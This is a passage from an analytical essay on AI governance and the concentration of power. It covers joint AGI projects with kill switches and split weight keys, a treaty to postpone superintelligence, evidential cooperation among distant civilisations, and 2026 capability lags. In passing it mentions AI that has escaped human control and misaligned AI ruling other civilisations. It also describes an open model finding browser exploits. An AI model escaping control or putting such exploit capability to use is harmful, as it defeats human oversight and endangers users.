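The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not train forbidden models or attack members. Those in good standing would receive some of the profits, along with promises to respect their sovereignty and give them a fair share of newly valuable resources.

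The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from passing major decisions alone. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The only check would then be the founders' rule, which would require six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a decision. But this rule appears only in Forethought's summary of the proposal and not in its draft treaty, which requires just two thirds of the votes.

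The United States might also take over the project after building AGI. To prevent this, the project would put half of its computing power in other founding countries and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divide them among the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures would make a takeover harder, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. Someone who copied a running model there would not need the other founders' permission.

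Renegotiation is the other protection, and it worked for Intelsat. The terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and the American company that had managed the system began to hand over control. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europeans could expect a stronger bargaining position later. Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow instead. The United States would then have less reason to give up votes just as they became most valuable, so a promise to renegotiate would give the other founders little protection unless they could still switch the project off.

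At best, this arrangement would divide power among nine independent governments, which answer to about 750 million people. Each government would cast its votes as a bloc, so a minority with the correct values would have no seat of its own. It would need influence within its own country, or resources that the project could not take away. On ordinary decisions, the government with 52 per cent of the votes could decide alone.

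### Postponing superintelligence

A treaty could preserve today's balance of power by stopping anyone from building the technology that would upset it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They mainly want to prevent AI from causing human extinction, but they also argue that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could.

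The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The two countries would pay to administer the treaty. Companies could continue to earn money from existing AI.

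Limits on computing alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a permitted training run could achieve what had previously taken 243 times as much computation. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which they say is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. If someone had already trained an AI that could do much of this research, governments would also have to control its use.

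Inspections, intelligence agencies and sanctions would discourage the United States or China from leaving the agreement, and other members could also disrupt a forbidden project. But the chips would still exist, so a country that left could start training quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might delay training by a decade or more, though it would do much more harm to everyone who uses AI.

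The treaty would create no new power-holders except through the two vetoes. It would leave existing states in place, and workers and soldiers could still refuse to cooperate wherever existing AI had not replaced them. The monitoring could help authoritarian governments, a risk that Scher and colleagues accept because they consider it smaller than the risk of the present course. Postponing superintelligence would not settle who eventually controls it. One possible condition they give for lifting the ban is a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, which would raise the same questions about votes and vetoes.

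### One project or several

A developer one month ahead of its rival loses its lead if it spends two months on safety tests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Forethought therefore tentatively favours a single international project, which could slow down at dangerous moments. To get far enough ahead, the project might fund training runs three to ten times as large as those that would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over the pace.

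But a project with no rivals is dangerous if someone captures it. A president who ignored the project's rules might gain the only advanced AI in the world, whereas someone who captured one of several companies would face others with similar systems. Bostrom does not favor either one company or several. Competition usually speeds up progress and lowers prices, but when companies compete, one may sell a harmful product that another refuses to sell.

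Forethought and Bostrom disagree more clearly about who should be in charge. Forethought argues that corporate rules were never designed or tested for governing political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Bostrom trusts established property law more than a new international body, which could take years to set up. But shareholders' rights depend on a state that is willing to restrain itself and is stronger than the company. If the company became stronger, nobody could enforce those rights against it.

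The number of projects is a poor guide to how many people will hold power. Three companies run by ten people each would put 30 people in charge, and their race might leave only one winner, which had promised nobody a veto. By contrast, a single project run by nine democracies could answer to hundreds of millions of voters. A joint project looks better for value trade than such a race if its members can still block decisions after it has built superintelligence. If they can't, separate projects look safer because more than one might survive.

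### What governments had agreed by late 2026

By early December 2026, no group of governments had founded a joint AGI project or signed a treaty to postpone superintelligence. The United States and China had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. Otherwise they had agreed only to talk, through the dialogue that Berkowitz reported in September and, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), through a channel they promised to set up for communicating about AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", does not mean that they are specifically about superintelligence.

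The two presidents still disagreed in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a day later that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

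Of the four proposals, open global investment is closest to existing practice, since anyone with enough money can already buy shares in several companies that develop AI or own stakes in developers. But such shares may carry little control, as Anthropic's plan to go public shows.

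## Cooperation with distant civilizations when power on Earth is concentrated

Treaties, shared projects and nuclear deterrence could all fail, and one ruler might end up controlling everything humanity owns. Nobody else on Earth would then have anything to offer the ruler in return for a better future. But the universe may contain many other civilisations, and the ruler might have reasons to cooperate with them. Some might expand towards Earth until they met the ruler's forces and could bargain directly. Others may be too far away even to exchange signals with Earth, so cooperation with them would have to work without contact.

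Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal to cooperate with distant agents one can never contact, because one's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. Oesterheld (2017) worked out the idea in detail in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Forethought argues that ECL could lead even a world dictator to spend resources on things that many civilisations value.

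### Playing against a near-copy

ECL rests on a disputed view of rational choice, which a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can illustrate. Suppose Anna plays against a near-copy who thinks exactly as she does but has forgotten one childhood memory. They choose in separate rooms, and each cares only about her own winnings. The table shows Anna's winnings.

| | Near-copy cooperates | Near-copy defects |
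|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Anna defects | $5 | $1 |

Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice would cause. Nothing Anna does can affect the other room. Defecting gets her $2 more if the near-copy cooperates and $1 more if the near-copy defects, so under this theory she should defect.

Under evidential decision theory, people compare what they should expect to happen given each choice they might make. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the two players choose alike. Anna can then expect $2.85 on average if she cooperates and only $1.20 if she defects, so she should cooperate. The same is true whenever the chance that they choose alike is above about 71 per cent.

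With more players, a much weaker connection is enough. Oesterheld adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each choose between taking $5 and giving $2 to each of the other 19. Each person gets $5 if everyone takes the money and $38 if everyone gives. By evidential reasoning, a player should give if doing so raises each other player's chance of giving by more than about 13 percentage points. With a billion other players, an increase of three in a billion would be enough.

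A very large universe might contain at least that many players. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little suffering is left. They could reduce it slightly further, or use the same resources to create a rich and happy society that distant agents would value 100 times as much. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art might live in a world that has plenty of art but also a lot of neglected suffering. If both reason alike, each can take their own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

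Two agents who reason in the same way can cooperate without checking what the other did. The recipient of an agent's help may be unable to return it, because the benefit can come from someone else who reasons in the same way. Agents who never cooperate may also receive help, but this doesn't matter as long as enough others cooperate.

### When cooperation pays

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the idea into a formal model. Each civilisation belongs to a type, which describes its values and circumstances, and is uncertain about the types of the others. With simplified symbols, the expected utility of a civilisation of type t is

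u(t, t) + (n − 1) × the sum over all types s of p(s | t) × u(s, t)

Here n is the number of civilisations, u(s, t) is the utility that a civilisation of type s produces for one of type t, and p(s | t) is the probability that a civilisation of type t assigns to any other civilisation being of type s. If n is very large, what a civilisation does for itself hardly affects the total utility. Whether cooperation benefits it then depends on which types it expects to find elsewhere and what they can do for it.

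A ruler who is certain that everyone else has the same values has nothing to gain from trade. The table shows how quickly the gains shrink as a civilisation becomes more confident that others share its values. The percentages are gains in expected utility over not cooperating, calculated from Treutlein's formulas for two types that can each spend resources on either type's values.

| Chance that another civilisation shares one's values | Gain if value rises with the square root of resources | Gain if value rises with the logarithm of resources |
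|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gains in the middle column fall fast because each type gives less to the other and expects fewer civilisations to give anything back. The gains in the last column, which assumes a billion units of resources, fall more slowly because a civilisation with logarithmic utility gives up very little by sharing. Two types with linear values that are equally good at producing what either wants would gain nothing from this kind of exchange, so they could gain from ECL only through goods that both value.

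The model assumes that value adds up across the universe. This fits the values of someone who cares about total happiness, but not those of someone who cares about average happiness.

Agents who cannot talk must also settle on the same compromise. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural choice, but finds that some agents may prefer to abandon it. In one example with three players, each of the first two can produce 3 units for itself, 2.5 for each of the two, or 2 for each of the three. The third can produce 3 units for itself or half a unit for each of the others. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.3 units each and the third about 5.7, but the first two would get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Distant civilisations might similarly have good reason to leave Earth out if its ruler could do little for them.

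### A dictator with distant partners

In Forethought's Earth-only model of shared goods, a dictator who values private goods 5 billion times as much as shared ones buys no shared goods at all. ECL could change this. Suppose there are 10¹² other agents with similar resources, all facing the same choice and all valuing the same shared goods. Each has a correlation of 1 per cent with the dictator, meaning that the dictator's choosing shared goods raises the chance that the other agent does so by one percentage point. None of them shares the dictator's private goals. (The number of agents and the correlation are illustrative and do not come from Forethought.)

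If the dictator moves one unit from private to shared goods, this is evidence that the others will move 10¹⁰ more units in total. The dictator needs at least 5 billion units of shared goods to make up for one private unit, so the dictator gains twice as much from the move as he gives up. The dictator can't gain by free-riding, because keeping the unit would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs.

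Small changes to these assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | Shared units expected elsewhere | Private units given up | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 billion | 1 | 2 |
| One exact copy of the dictator also exists | 10 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Nine exact copies exist | 10 billion | 10 | 0.2 |
| Correlation is 0.1 per cent | 1 billion | 1 | 0.2 |
| There are only 10¹¹ other agents | 1 billion | 1 | 0.2 |

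An exact copy matters so much because it always makes the same choice as the dictator. Suppose the dictator wants as many simulations of themselves as possible, wherever those simulations are. When the dictator gives up one unit of simulations, the copy does too, and the dictator minds both losses equally, so a single copy is enough to use up the whole margin.

A bigger universe doesn't solve this problem, because it would contain more copies as well as more partners. With a correlation of 1 per cent, private goods are the better choice if there is more than one exact copy for every 500 billion other agents, however large the universe is.

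A dictator whose private goals are purely personal, such as having palaces to live in, gets nothing from a distant copy's palaces. Forethought notes that someone might also value only the simulations they bring about themselves. For such people the benefit keeps growing with the number of partners, and Forethought suggests that it could exceed 10³⁰ units of shared goods for each unit given up. But Forethought reports internal disagreement about how often agents who reason alike also want the same private things, and so about how large the benefit is.

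A calculation by Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, gives a much smaller effect. It asks how much more someone should care about helping a random distant civilisation once they accept ECL. If f is the average overlap between their values and those of other civilisations, the answer is

1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

where b/a compares their influence, through correlation, on civilisations that do not share their values with their influence on those that do. Finnveden guesses that f is about 18 per cent and b/a about one third, which makes helping others about 2.5 times as important as before. He calls these numbers terrible and expects the true figure to lie somewhere between 1.5 and 10.

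The effect is small partly because someone whose values overlap with others' by 18 per cent already has a reason to help them. For a dictator whose goals almost nobody shares, f is close to zero and the multiplier can be very large. The multiplier is smaller, though, if the dictator's choices are mostly evidence about agents with the same goals.

### What would have to be true

The universe would have to contain a great many suitable agents. Oesterheld thinks this is likely, because several theories in physics imply a universe far larger than the part we can see. Some imply an infinite universe, which is a problem because both sides of the dictator's calculation could then be infinite. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and finds it plausible that solving this problem would leave the conclusions intact. He is more worried that there may be nearly as many value systems as civilisations.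 Any one system would then have few supporters elsewhere, and help from others might no longer outweigh what a civilisation could do for itself.

The ruler would also have to accept evidential decision theory or something like it, which many experts don't. Oesterheld cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30 per cent of philosophers gave the causal answer to a standard test case and about 20 per cent gave the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer.

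Critics argue that treating a correlation as a reason to act leads to absurd choices. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Chewing gum is then evidence of having the gene, so an evidential reasoner might seem bound to refuse gum even though it would help. Oesterheld replies that near-copies choose alike because they follow the same reasoning, which is different from sharing a gene. Some decision theories therefore recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a near-copy. This answers the objection but doesn't show that cooperating is right.

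A ruler who favoured causal decision theory might still promise to cooperate with copies created later, since the promise would affect what those copies did, but it would not affect civilisations that already exist. A ruler who was unsure between causal and evidential decision theory could weigh them by what is at stake under each. But if the dictator in the example gave evidential decision theory only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected benefit would fall a hundredfold, and the dictator would need 50 times as many partners to break even.

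Perhaps the hardest question is whether rulers' choices are correlated with those of very different agents. Someone's choices might be correlated only with those of close copies, who probably want the same things and so have little to trade. Oesterheld doubts this, because agents can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goal. Some agents might also react in the opposite way, becoming less likely to cooperate, but he expects evolution to produce few such minds.

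Knowing too much about what others will do can also weaken the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker has learned from years of earlier games to predict players' choices almost perfectly, and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will keep the money. The player's choice is then no longer much evidence of what the others will do. A ruler whose AI could accurately predict distant civilisations would be in a similar position. Agents could avoid this by committing to cooperate before they learned such things, but a ruler might learn them first.

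A ruler might also look for a reason to be exempt from cooperating. Dennis, one of Oesterheld's imaginary players, would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the other players have no special reason to favour Dennis, and are more likely to exempt themselves. Someone who took power by betraying allies may be especially used to making exceptions for themselves.

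Working out what one's choice is evidence of poses a deeper problem. Each agent is trying to predict agents who are making the same kind of prediction, so nobody can settle the correlations first and then choose. Treutlein quotes Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, as saying that this problem is related to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. Superintelligent advisers might solve it, but they might also conclude that the correlations are negligible.

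Even a ruler willing to cooperate with distant civilizations would have to know what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has argued that small mistakes about values can be disastrous. For example, a mind that understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld is less worried. If the values of evolved species lie close together, a slightly mistaken attempt to help one species will probably help another, but it may help nobody if their values form small, widely separated clusters.

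Finally, the ruler has to care at least a little about places they will never see. Finnveden leaves civilisations with purely local goals out of the calculation because they have no reason to take part. ECL can magnify a concern only a five-billionth as strong as the ruler's selfish wishes, but it would make no difference to a ruler who had no such concern, or to one who always spent the same fraction of resources on moral causes, however much good the spending did.

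Forethought suggests that institutions that kept thinking might converge on similar behaviour if ECL works. But a ruler who had halted philosophy to keep their values from drifting might never consider the argument for ECL, and so might never discover this reason to share.

If these five conditions (a large universe, the right decision theory, real correlation, overlapping values and a ruler who cares about distant places) each had an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 3 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, since such a ruler might also be more willing to study decision theory. Even so, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) looks too uncertain to be a good reason for accepting concentrated power on Earth.

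### When expanding civilisations meet

Physical contact would not require this theory. Suppose Earth's civilisation and another one are a billion light years apart and start expanding at the same time, each at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, their borders would meet halfway after a billion years. If the other civilisation had started 500 million years earlier, they would meet 750 million years after Earth's expansion began, and Earth's civilisation would have covered only 375 million of the billion light years. The expansion of the universe would delay the meeting, and civilisations far enough apart would never meet.

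Nobody knows how far away the nearest expanding civilisation is, so these figures show only the timescale. A ruler would have to stay in power for a very long time to still be ruling when the two civilisations' borders met. Forethought treats alien civilisations as the main exception to its claim that a dominant institution could keep its position, because the aliens might already be stronger at first contact. A much stronger civilisation could take what it wanted without trading.

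A locked-in ruler would still have reasons to trade with an alien civilisation if neither could easily conquer the other. The ruler could bargain even with fixed goals, unless those goals ruled it out. Suppose the ruler owns 1,000 galaxies full of suffering digital workers, and treating them well would reduce the galaxies' total output by a thousandth. An alien civilisation that cared about suffering could offer two galaxies in return for better treatment. The ruler would gain two galaxies and lose only one galaxy's worth of output.

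The aliens would need some way to check that the ruler kept the bargain. The aliens' concern about suffering would also give the ruler a reason to create more of it and demand concessions to stop, so contact with a cruel ruler could make things worse. Even an honest bargain would come only after the ruler had used the galaxies nearest Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and no later trade could change what had happened there.

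Some regimes might refuse to bargain at all. Finnveden discusses how people might prevent AI that has escaped human control from becoming spiteful or unwilling to compromise, or from making bad commitments early on, any of which could harm its dealings with other civilisations. The same precautions would make sense for AI that serves a ruler, but a ruler who valued a reputation for never giving way might reject them.

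### Whose values would benefit

Trade at the border with an alien civilization would serve Earth's ruler and the aliens. People on Earth with the correct values would have nothing to offer, so they would benefit only if the aliens happened to share some of those values.

ECL would lead the dictator to serve a wider group, but not their own subjects in particular. Oesterheld argues that every cooperator should pursue the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values. The correct values would carry very little weight if they were linear and only one cooperator in a million held them. The dictator would promote them only where they overlapped with other views or where helping them took unusually few resources.

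Overlap in values could still matter a great deal. Forethought hopes that goods which appeal to many kinds of minds are more likely to be the morally best use of resources than goods that appeal only to humans. But civilisations capable of ECL may be a biased sample. They might agree mainly on survival, growth and knowledge because these help almost anyone who wants power, even if they have no value in themselves.

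The partners could also be cruel. Oesterheld imagines sadists playing Hofstadter's game, with hours in which they may torture someone as the prize. If they reason evidentially, they cooperate, and total torture increases. A ruler's choices might be most closely correlated with those of other rulers who took power in similar ways, and such rulers might share a wish for obedience or revenge.

AI that does not share its makers' values may control many distant civilisations. Finnveden finds the case for cooperating with such AI weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved species, since the AI's choices may be less like ours. If a ruler did cooperate with it, some of Earth's resources would also go towards the AI's goals. Animals, digital workers and others who hold no power anywhere would still depend on one of the cooperators caring about them.

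## Present leads in AI and published estimates of how power will be divided

Since nobody can count on help from distant civilisations, the prospects for value trade depend on how likely power is to stay divided on Earth. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, but researchers measure how far apart the leading AI developers and countries are, and several writers have published judgements about how the contest between them might end.

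### Leads at the end of 2026

No company had a large public lead in AI in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind at 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points more than Astra. The order of close rivals is uncertain, and in a later issue of the newsletter Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 72 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5.

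Open-weight models spread AI more widely because anyone with enough chips can run their published weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

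Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may be a better guide.

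The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) quotes an estimate of the American lead in AI from Sullivan, a former US national security adviser. Dan Wang, an expert on China and technology policy, gives a slightly longer estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Who is behind | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, on general ability | 93 days | Raschka, 3 December |
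| Best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka, 3 December |
| Best open models, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open model, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| China, behind the United States | About 6 months | Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson |
| China, behind the United States | 6–9 months | Wang, in Freedom Frequency |

Sullivan's and Wang's figures are judgements, and some test results make the race look closer. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

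The gap in computing power is much wider. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts the American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent and China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent. A chip in China therefore provides, on average, about half as much computing power as one elsewhere. Epoch relies largely on customs records, so smuggling could make China's true share larger.

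These shares could change quickly. The computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 60 per cent of all the capacity ever added is less than a year old, so a country that began buying or making far more chips could catch up within a few years. The American share is currently growing.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which Parrack puts at nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, more computing power lets a country run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies equally shared 72 per cent of the world's computing power, each would have 18 per cent, less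 than twice what a single Chinese project could have.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

A six-month lag matters more when AI improves faster. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

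Epoch AI found that open models' four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If all developers progressed twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points.

Some abilities grow by a constant percentage, and for these a faster pace matters even more, because doubling the pace squares the ratio between the leader's ability and its rival's. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. A leader six months ahead can then complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If the length doubles every two months instead, the leader's tasks are 8 times as long.

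If only the leader sped up, the lag in months would also grow. A follower that kept its old pace while the leader moved twice as fast would fall another six months behind every year. Raschka's figures do not show this. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The best open developers therefore seem to have sped up too, perhaps by copying the leaders or by using AI in their own research. But METR's estimate is recent and covers one company, so a widening lag might not be visible yet.

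The true lag might also be hidden. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If an American company's best private model is four months ahead of its best public one, and Moonshot releases everything it has, a public lag of three months means a true lag of seven. If Moonshot also held back a model four months ahead of its public one, the true lag would be three months.

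A follower can still do serious damage with older AI. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, the best open model in Barry's comparison, attack Firefox in an offline test. Developers publish security fixes before the fixes reach users, and the model used those fixes to work out how to break into six recent versions for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. Abilities like this may help weaker parties resist a leader, but anyone who wants to make threats can use them too.

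### What the published judgements estimate

Lags do not directly show how likely one actor is to dominate, so the other main evidence is published judgements, which address different questions.

| Who | What they estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2005) | Life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which could be democratic | More likely than not |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | One AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump in AI | Over 30% |
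| MacAskill, for Forethought (2025) | One country or coalition will become far more powerful than all others, given an intelligence explosion | He expects it, but gives no figure |
| Finnveden and colleagues, for Forethought (2023) | A society that stays stable for a trillion years is possible | At least 20% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, as MacAskill cited it in 2025 | Somebody will build AGI by 2045 | 77% |

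MacAskill's judgement bears most directly on whether several powers will survive. He expects one country or coalition to pull far ahead even if the world avoids rule by a very small group. Like Davidson, he thinks accelerating growth could make even a small lead decisive. But if a coalition of democracies pulled far ahead, value systems could still trade a great deal.

He also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the long-run future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate supports the idea that decisions about power could soon have lasting effects, but it does not include a probability that power will be concentrated.

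Finnveden and colleagues give 20 per cent as a lower bound that they think the arguments support fairly robustly, and their own best guess is higher. The figure concerns only what is possible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders could never change. Multiplying it by the chance of a dictatorship would also be too strict a test of the threat to trade, since a dictatorship could ruin the prospects for trade without lasting a trillion years.

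The Metaculus figure concerns only when AGI will arrive, so it does not belong in a calculation that assumes transformative AI has already arrived. Historical base rates are also hard to use because no past state system had AI, though many came under one dominant power.

### Combining the judgements

A plural order that supports value trade needs three conditions. Call their probabilities A, B and C:

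- A is the chance that no single actor comes to dominate the world for a long time.
- B is the chance that, if so, ordinary citizens keep real control in at least one leading power.
- C is the chance that, if both hold, the rules let people keep their resources and trade for what they value.

The chance that all three hold is A × B × C.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 70 per cent, and one actor comes to dominate in 75 per cent of cases with an explosion and 25 per cent without. The overall chance of domination is then 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so A is 40 per cent. If B and C are each 50 per cent, the chance of a plural order that supports trade is 10 per cent.

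The result is very sensitive to these guesses. If all three probabilities were 20 percentage points lower, it would be about 2 per cent, and if they were all 20 points higher, about 29 per cent. Raising A alone by 10 points adds 2.5 points, while raising B or C alone by the same amount adds 2, because a product increases most when the smallest factor is raised.

But the product leaves out trade under a single dominant power. Suppose that citizens keep real control in 25 per cent of the cases where one actor dominates. That figure is lower than B because only the winner's institutions matter, and because tightly controlled countries and companies may find it easier to pull ahead. If the rules permit trade in half of those cases, domination adds 7.5 percentage points (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5), bringing the total chance of value trade to 17.5 per cent.

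The table shows what happens if one condition becomes 10 percentage points more likely. The increase for citizens' control and for rules that permit trade applies both with and without a dominant power.

| Change | Trade among several powers | Trade under one dominant power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| No lasting domination: 40% to 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Citizens keep control: 10 points more likely | 12% | 10.5% | 22.5% |
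| Rules permit trade: 10 points more likely | 12% | 9% | 21% |

Citizens' control now makes the most difference, and preventing domination makes the least. Preventing domination helps only to the extent that trade is more likely among several powers than under one. For someone who thinks a dominant power would always end up under narrow rule, the third column is zero, and preventing domination again matters most per point.

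In this example, citizens keep control in 35 per cent of all cases (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25), but in 50 per cent of the cases where no one dominates. The probability of trade among several powers depends on the second figure, so multiplying A and C by 35 per cent would give 7 per cent instead of the correct 10 per cent.

The example also treats every case of trade as equally good, although satiable values stand to gain much more from it than linear ones. A fuller calculation would multiply each probability by the share of achievable value that trade would bring.

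Most of the available measurements, such as AI test scores and chip counts, help to show whether one country or company is pulling away. They are of little use for judging whether citizens could still refuse an order or vote out their leaders. Tracking how much of the army and civil service a government has automated, who can change those systems' instructions, and how many people could stop them would be more useful for that.
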